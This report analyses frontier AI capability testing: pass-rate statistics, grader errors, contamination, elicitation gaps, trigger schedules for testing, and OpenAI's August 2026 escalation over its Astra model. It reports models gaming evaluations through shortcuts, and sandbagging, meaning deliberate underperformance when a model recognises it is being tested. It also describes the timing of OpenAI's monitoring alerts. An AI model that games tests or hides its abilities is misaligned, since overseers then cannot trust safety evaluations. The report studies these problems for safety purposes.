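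The rule also counts all costs and harms equally, whoever bears them. The company and its customers bear most of the cost of a false alarm, while an attack would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. Suppose the company expects to suffer only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. If it counts only its own losses, its break-even probability with four weeks to confirmation is 83%, compared with 20% for society. It could honestly calculate a one-third chance that its model is dangerous and still decide to wait, even though escalating would be better for society.

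The error can also go the other way. If customers bear 8 of the 10 units of loss from a false alarm, and the company fears being blamed for the whole of any attack, its break-even probability falls to 5%. It would then restrict scientists and security professionals too readily, because they would bear most of the loss.

Governments could correct part of this by making companies liable for more of the harm or by setting the values themselves. The EU's code mostly leaves the values to the companies. Each signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them in a framework it sends to the EU's AI Office. If companies also had to state their estimates of c, h and d in that framework, the office could challenge a particular number before a model was ready for release.

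## How far preliminary test results can be wrong

The hypothetical quick test in the break-even examples flagged 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Nobody knows those rates for a real test. Researchers can at least measure how much a score changes when they repeat a test or run it differently.

Some of the error in a preliminary score is random. A model takes a slightly different path on each attempt, so it may score above or below its usual level. Other errors push the score in one direction. If testers give a model too little time or poor tools, it will score too low however often they repeat the test. People who want to wait for confirmation tend to worry about lucky or inflated scores, while people who want to act sooner tend to worry about hidden ability. Both worries are justified, but repeating the same test reduces only the random error.

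### Random error in a pass rate

If a model passes a share p of n independent attempts, the standard error of its pass rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

This is roughly how far the measured rate typically falls from the rate the model would show over a very long series of attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. No earlier model had completed it at all. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, as it reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

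The success rate doubled, rising by 30 points, but the standard errors are 14 points for the first result and 15 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 21 points, so the improvement is only 1.4 standard errors. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes were split by chance, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. AISI had better evidence of an improvement from a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had not completed.

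Each result is also imprecise by itself. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the newer one. If a developer had set an alert threshold at a 50% success rate, neither result would have shown whether the checkpoint's true rate was above or below it.

The formula fails when a model never succeeds, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. If the true rate is 5%, the model will fail all ten attempts 60% of the time. Testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

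### What repeated runs can fix

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three models across a total of 12 set-ups, running the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times in each set-up, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a single set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

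Averaging several runs reduces this error, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from that research, in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

A model's overall score can also stay steady across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same test on the coding model GLM-5.1 five times. The model's overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. But of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave inconsistent results on the other 16. A preliminary signal often rests on one alarming success rather than an average, so a developer should repeat the task that produced it.

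Repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set of short cybersecurity tests would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. More attempts at these six would have added almost no information. AISI needed more long tasks, because others of that length might be harder or easier for a model.

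Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has 40 tasks in eight groups of five, each group built around a different piece of software, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of tasks is 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13. At a 50% pass rate, the standard error rises from 8 percentage points to 14.

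The steps of a simulated attack are even more closely connected, because a model that gets stuck on one step may never try the next. The older Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network that forms part of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show the checkpoint was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Mistakes by the grader

Many tests use another AI model to grade the answers. If a grader accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model with a true success rate of p will appear to have a rate of

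p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model succeeds 5% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The measured success rate would be 9.5%, nearly double the true rate, and half of the apparent successes would be wrong answers. A grader that is right 95% of the time is therefore good enough for a model that usually succeeds, but poor at detecting rare, dangerous successes.

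Running more attempts doesn't remove an AI grader's errors, because the grader keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Testers have to compare a sample of its decisions with those of human experts. AISI published a statistical framework for assessing AI graders in July 2025. In many cybersecurity tests, software can grade the result by checking whether the model has retrieved a hidden piece of text, which avoids most of the problem.

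### One attempt or many

Testers also have to decide how many attempts a model gets. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. But it solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so testers can't tell from a single-attempt score how much extra attempts would help.

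The right measure depends on who might misuse the model. A hacker can often run it many times and see immediately when an attack has worked, so the relevant measures are whether it ever succeeds and how much each success costs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a long attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would cost about $200 per success, which is very little for a serious attack. OpenAI's rule of counting one success in 16 attempts as a pass makes sense for this kind of attacker.

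The success rate on a single attempt matters more when failure has serious consequences or is hard to recognise. A novice with five different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. A hacker who fails against a well-defended network may alert its defenders, but AISI's early simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A developer should choose the measure before it sees the results. For example, DeepSWE would be below a 50% alert threshold on one measure and above it on another.

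### Scores that are too high

A model may pass a test because it has already seen the answers. Testers call this contamination. It can happen when the questions or close variants were in the training data, or when the model can find them online during the test.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, explain why it is hard to keep a model from passing a test with an answer it has memorised or looked up. In their example, a model has to find and exploit a flaw in some code. If the task was in its training data, the model may write out a solution from memory. If it wasn't, the model may still find a description of the flaw on the internet. The testers can cut off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have it.

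How much contamination matters depends on the capability threshold. A model that has memorised a known attack could still help someone repeat it, so the result is relevant to a threshold about known threats. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model could discover new attacks.

Models also find shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from shortcuts. METR (2026) warned that its later measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it detected and treated shortcuts.

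AISI found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI said that "cheating" didn't necessarily mean the models intended to deceive anyone, and it found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

A flawed task can make a model's score too low or too high. OpenAI lists missing files, unreliable services and wrong answer keys as flaws that make a model look less capable than it is, and answers left in hidden files as a flaw that makes it look more capable. The faulty logging service in the GPT-5.3-Codex tests worked much like a hidden answer.

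Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to real harm. AISI started the models inside the simulated networks, so they didn't have to break in first, and the networks behind the early results were weakly defended. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Repeating the same test wouldn't have answered that question, so AISI had to build a harder test.

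### How much ability a test can miss

The elicitation gap has grown in at least one respect. Until late 2025, giving a model more time on a cybersecurity task rarely changed the result, because most models could not keep their work coherent for long. AISI and the security laboratory Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

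*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects. In the main experiment, the AISI researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the token limits, let each model summarise its earlier work when it ran short of memory, and allowed it to submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five without. The table gives the average gains in points.

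| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
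| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because that test had only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models. More tokens helped very little on the two software tests, where the usual limits were already high, and on HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

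The gains from letting a model give more answers probably overstate what some users would get, because the model received credit if any answer was correct, even if it later switched to a different answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether it was right and 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker gets that kind of feedback whenever an attack works, but someone asking for an untested laboratory method doesn't.

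The largest gap was in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a task the leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough, since AISI had earlier said that its longest task took 12 hours. But no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped every run at 10 million would never have seen a model complete it, no matter how many runs it did.

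The software around a model, called a harness, can matter just as much. It gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one harness and 34.9% with another. Changing only the randomness setting raised DeepSWE's score from 20.4% to 31.4%. These differences are much larger than the few points of variation between identical runs.

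None of these studies shows how much a model would gain from further training. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and described the gains as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out of a model. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for testers to match the access an attacker would have, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected material) if the company plans to release its weights. It also calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal can look like an inability.

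Newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a developer can't measure the elicitation gap once and keep using that figure. An allowance for the gap in a safety margin, like the invented 8 points in the earlier example, would soon be out of date.

### When a model may be holding back

The methods above assume that a model is trying to do well. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises findings by OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research that leading models can reliably distinguish tests from real use, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically.

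Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform by letting it learn that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model answered every question correctly in both versions of Apollo's question-and-answer test, so Apollo found little evidence that it was holding back. But in 52% of the samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the control samples. It might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

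Sandbagging mainly weakens negative results, because a model can hide an ability but can't complete a difficult task by pretending to have one. With the invented test from the start of this section and a 10% starting estimate that the model is dangerous, a pass lowers the probability to 1.4%. If three in ten of the dangerous models that the test would have caught hold back, the test flags only 63% of dangerous models, and a pass leaves the probability at 4.9%. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that holds back once may do so every time, which would make the average precise but still wrong.

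OpenAI's framework gives testers two options if they find that a model can and does sandbag. They can find a way of testing that overcomes it, or they can use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate this bound. One simple way would be to count every suspicious failure as a success. For example, if a model passed 20 of 50 tasks and testers suspected that it held back on ten of the others, they would treat its score as 60%, not 40%. This would cause more false alarms, but it would stop a model from lowering its risk rating by failing on purpose.

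OpenAI treats ordinary test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound. That seems right when a company wants to leave safeguards off, because it then needs to know the most the model could do. A reassuring score would be easier to interpret if the company also published an estimate of how much better the model might do with more effort, and used the higher figure for its decision.

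### When the top score is too low

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A score of 100% shows that a model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it could do.

When AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without a token limit in the spring of 2026, the models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate the length of task they could handle. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but the resulting score could badly mislead a developer that used it to decide whether a model was below a capability threshold.

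AISI also built harder tests, and models have already solved the hardest one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their cybersecurity safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

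Twelve successes out of 12 are unlikely to be luck, since they imply a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. The model would clearly have passed a capability threshold defined as beating a network like this one. The result would not show whether it had passed a higher threshold, because the model could have barely reached the level of Zero Energy or be far beyond it.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, which left little room to measure a better model. A separate, harder test, which involves finding unknown flaws in real systems, could still register an improvement. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none at the highest level, Elite. That zero doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

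### What a first result justifies

After a positive result, reviewers should first check the record of the run for a shortcut, a leaked answer or a grading mistake, which is usually much faster than organising a new expert trial. If they find none, the model did complete the task, even if it fails in later runs. The developer then has good reason to tell decision-makers and take easily reversible precautions. But it still hasn't shown that the model has reached the capability threshold, because the task may be easier than causing the harm the threshold describes.

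A negative result justifies less than a positive one, because it shows only that the model failed with a particular budget and set of tools. It is more reassuring if the testers removed refusals, used a strong harness and found that raising the budget further did not let the model solve harder tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" based on that last check. A low score from a short run with a small budget is a weak reason to cancel the longer tests.

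Rerunning a test is worthwhile when random error could change the decision, for instance when the score is within about two standard errors of the alert threshold. At the newer Mythos checkpoint's 60% success rate, going from 10 attempts to 40 would cut the standard error from 15 percentage points to 8. The delay can be short because a developer with enough computing power can run automated attempts at the same time, so if one takes five hours, 40 may take little longer. A trial with human volunteers is much harder to repeat, so resolving the same statistical doubt could take weeks.

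If the result is probably wrong because the budget was too small, the harness was poor or the model was holding back, the team should change the test before running it again. If the test is saturated, the team should add harder tasks.

Reruns can also bias the outcome if a developer orders them only when a model is flagged. Suppose the developer repeats the invented test after each flag and drops the finding unless the second run also flags the model. If the errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 20% to 4%, but the share of dangerous models caught also falls, from 90% to 81%. A team under pressure to release a model might even keep rerunning the test until the model passes. A developer can avoid this bias by deciding beforehand how many runs to do, counting all of them, and repeating the test for models that score just below the alert threshold as well as those just above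 it.

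## How much a model changes between tests

A test result describes one version of a model, and the developer may have a more capable version before anyone has confirmed the finding. The worked example of a safety margin allowed for this by assuming the model gained 2 points a week. The case for escalating early is stronger if real models can gain a lot of ability while the longer tests are running than if they improve slowly and steadily.

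A saved checkpoint doesn't change while specialists study it. If the developer stops training and tests the exact copy that staff are using, people can get more out of the model only by finding better ways to use it. But if training continues, staff may soon be using a model with several more weeks of training than the one being tested.

### What sets off a new round of tests

Developers use four main kinds of trigger. The examples in the table come from METR's comparison of company policies as of December 2025.

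| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Microsoft repeats its quick assessment at least every six months | A large gain soon after a test |
| Added training compute | Anthropic ran full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute | Gains from new tools or more effort at run time |
| A measured jump in ability | Google DeepMind reassesses a model after a material increase in performance | A jump in a skill that the routine tests don't cover |
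| A planned release | OpenAI covers every frontier model it plans to release | Danger during training and internal use |

Most developers combine several triggers. Microsoft also tests during and after pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and before deployment. The South Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold, and uses computing power as a rough indicator of that growth. Amazon tests during training and before release but sets no interval.

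OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't require tests at fixed intervals either. It covers planned releases, some agents that only staff use, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company picks a checkpoint to assess during development. This depends on the forecast being right, and forecasts are most likely to miss models that improve faster than expected.

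Anthropic has changed its testing interval more than once. Under its first policy, it had to test every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late because its teams were still refining their methods. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That was a good reason, though doubling the interval seems a large response to a three-day delay. A hurried test can easily miss what a model can do, and some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered.

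The company also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" in its first policy. It couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk as long as abilities rose smoothly with scale, but warned it might need numerical predictions later.

From October 2024, Anthropic routinely checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified after a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky areas, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure those improvements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique, objected that "routinely" was weaker than a firm promise to run full tests every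 six months. A reply argued that the policy already made that promise, but in practice it did so only if Anthropic ran the preliminary check often enough, and "routinely" sets no specific interval.

The February 2026 rewrite replaced this rule with deadlines for publishing risk analyses. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

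The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. The internal rule doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, which may be reasonable if the main danger from these weapons starts with outside users. But it sets no deadline for checking an early warning about weapons capabilities in an unreleased model.

### Why computing power is a poor clock

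Computing power is an attractive trigger because a developer can count it during training, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 got about 44 times as much out of each unit of computing power as one in 2019. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the figures may not hold for leading developers.

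Effective compute is meant to include such gains. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the old six-month limit would have triggered a test first. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold increase would take less than four months and the compute trigger would come first, so it made sense to have both triggers.

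Even effective compute is hard to calculate when the gains come after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

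OpenAI has proposed measuring pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Several developers could then agree not to go below a given loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to computing power alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Under a test schedule based on loss, GPT-4o and o3 would have counted as nearly the same model.

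Some capability gains need no training, as AISI found when it gave models larger token budgets. The EU's code therefore also lets developers schedule lighter tests based on run-time computing power, user access and the tools a model can use. A developer that tracks only the training run could give a model a network connection and a token budget 20 times as large without triggering a new test.

### How fast recent models have improved

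OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall by 0.036 in twelve weeks, a drop that would have taken about 20 months at the old rate.

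The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, with the first results around March 2026, which fits the date of the change in slope. If gw is right, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up. But a single burst of improvement can also make a test result out of date. In either case, a developer that tested its best model in January and not again until April would have missed the improvement in between.

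The length of software tasks that models can complete at a 50% success rate also suggests rapid progress. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, compared with every 196.5 days over the whole record. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the trend, put the doubling time for the most recent models at about 3.5 months. It also plotted a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

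Predictions from this trend have been unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4, so some of the apparent increase may be measurement error.

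The error is probably getting larger, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR sometimes publishes its estimates well after a model's release, or skips a model entirely, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Developers therefore can't rely on METR to detect a jump in a model they are still training.

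Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration, in three of four broader measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. But an industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 may be a delayed effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning. A developer that used the industry average to schedule its tests in late 2025 could have underestimated how much its own models would improve between them.

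AISI's cybersecurity tests measure something closer to an actual danger. In April 2026 a model completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, for the first time, and by December OpenAI's Astra models had beaten Zero Energy, a hardened one. That is a lot of progress in about eight months, but it can't be converted into a weekly rate because the difference in difficulty between the two networks is unknown.

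Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, The News International quoted Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, but they still make it harder to use Google as evidence that nothing has changed.

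Most of this evidence compares different models, but a team checking a finding needs to know how much one model improves during its own training, and there is much less evidence about that. The difference between AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could easily be luck. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guessed from the dates of Anthropic's models on a METR graph that each of two pairs was two checkpoints of one model. Each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress on an index that was rising by 29 points a year. If that guess is right, changes within one model can be fairly small.

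### What two, four or twelve weeks can change

METR's doubling time makes it possible to estimate how much the leading models improve during a check. If task length doubles every D days, then after t days it has grown by a factor of

2^(t / D).

With D at 130.8 days, the increase over four weeks is 16%, since 2^(28 / 130.8) = 1.16. The table also shows the slower trend from METR's whole record and the faster one from *METR Time Horizons*.

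| Time spent checking | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 130.8 days | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 4 weeks | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 12 weeks | 34% | 56% | 73% |

On the middle trend, a model that could handle 10-hour tasks would be followed after four weeks by one that could handle 11.6-hour tasks, and after twelve weeks by one that could handle 15.6-hour tasks. The four-week change is small compared with the measurement error, since the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was nearly four times the bottom. For a check lasting two to four weeks, a developer on this trend should probably worry more about whether the first result was right than about how much the model has improved since. After twelve weeks, the improvement matters much more. Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 lasted nine months, long enough for task length to quadruple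 on this trend.

The same growth can matter a great deal if the model starts close to a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10-hour task. A model at 9.5 hours would reach it in about 10 days on the middle trend, while a model at 5 hours would need 131 days. A team that reports a worrying score should therefore say how far the model seems to be from the threshold as well as how fast models are improving.

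A general trend like this is a poor forecast for any specific danger. METR measures software tasks, and a model can get much better at software without getting better at helping a novice grow a virus. The reverse can also happen if engineers train a model on biology or give it a tool that removes one obstacle. Models also improve in steps. The trend predicts a gain of about 50% over the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but METR's central estimates rose by almost 150%. A developer can use the trend to decide how often to test, but not to conclude that a particular model is still safe.

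### How testing effort affects the delay

Bova and colleagues simulate how the quality of a developer's tests interacts with the speed of progress. They place every danger on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate, k, for each level. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level at which a test has detected it. Without false alarms, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

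If k is constant, the chance that tests have detected a crossing once the model is x points past the threshold is

1 − e^(−kx).

The results for their strong and weak sets of tests correspond to k values of about 2 and 0.5. When a model is one point past the threshold, there is an 86% chance that the strong set has detected the crossing and a 39% chance that the weak set has. The estimates also settle about 1/k below the true level, which is half a point for the strong set and two points for the weak one.

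In the simulation, danger rises by one point per time step. If one step took 12 weeks, the strong set's average delay of 0.5 steps would be six weeks, and the weak set's delay of 1.5 steps would be 18 weeks. If progress were twice as fast, both delays would halve, but the model would be just as far past the threshold when the tests detected this, and the developer would have less time to respond before danger rose another point. If the developer tests only at checkpoints, the wait for the next checkpoint adds to the delay.

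Which capability levels a developer tests matters as much as how many tests it has. If it concentrates on abilities just beyond its current models, it keeps underestimating what models can do, and the errors build up. If it tests mainly for the threshold itself, it can't tell when models are approaching it and may not have safeguards ready. When Bova and colleagues put most of the testing above level 6, with the threshold still at 5, the average delay in detection grew by about one step. When they moved the threshold above the highest well-tested level, both sets of tests missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

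An average delay can also be misleading because it leaves out crossings that the tests miss altogether. With few tests above level 6, the weak set's average delay fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but the tests now missed many crossings.

In the theoretical model, competition makes all this worse. Developers fund good tests early on, then cut spending on new ones as the rewards for releasing quickly increase. Nothing seems wrong until AI models become too capable for the early tests to measure accurately, and by then the models may have already passed the threshold. A developer that starts investing in new tests late has to spend more in less time and knows less about how quickly the danger has been rising.

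Bova and colleagues chose their detection rates for illustration rather than estimating them from real tests. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, especially the assumption that there are no false alarms. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for predicting how many weeks late a real company would be.

They also describe a failure that better tests wouldn't fix. A test may detect a danger promptly, but staff facing a tight deadline may dismiss the warning as a false alarm and then put their effort into tests that justify the dismissal. The company would then treat the model as safer than it is, even though the detection delay was short.

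## OpenAI's Astra model from first warning to confirmation

OpenAI received two warnings about its own models in the summer of 2026. In late June, staff decided that the first did not justify stopping a test, and two weeks later agents in the same kind of test broke into another company's systems. The second, in early August, concerned a new model, Astra. This time OpenAI restricted the model while its experts were still working out what it could do.

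Of the public examples of early escalation, Astra has the most complete timeline. OpenAI published the dates when it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, when it announced confirmation, and when it released the model. Claude Opus 4 has no confirmation date.

### The dates

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early August | A few days of internal tests produced the preliminary signal |
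| 6 or 7 August | OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced this and restricted work on Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | AISI published its own results |

OpenAI's posts differ by a day on when it reached its conclusion. On 7 August it wrote that it had done so "last night", but on 18 August it gave the date as 7 August. The lead time was therefore 25 or 26 days. It may have been a little shorter, since OpenAI could have settled the question some days before it told the public.

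The time between the first signal and the escalation is less clear. OpenAI mentioned tests "over the past few days", so its leaders seem to have heard within a week, but it didn't say which day it got the first surprising score.

### What OpenAI did on preliminary evidence

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI isolated Astra, limited its access to networks and tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new controls. It also encrypted the model's checkpoints and tightened access to them. New versions had to pass alignment tests, which look for signs that a model will act against its instructions, before staff could use them. Even then, only a limited group could use a new version as a coding agent at first.

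OpenAI also extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday work by staff. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to clear the alert, so a dangerous action could continue for up to an hour even if everyone meets the deadlines.

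Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued. On 18 August a "significant number" of other workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. That order makes sense because safety research helps OpenAI decide whether the rest can resume.

In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) quoted OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". OpenAI acted before it was sure, but it chose measures of intermediate severity.

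### Whether the halt rule applied

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. If the report was right, a partial pause fell short of the commitment.

But Fortune left out a qualification in OpenAI's own post that day, which referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On a literal reading, the halt rule therefore didn't apply yet. OpenAI's actions in August fit the framework's milder rule for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical.

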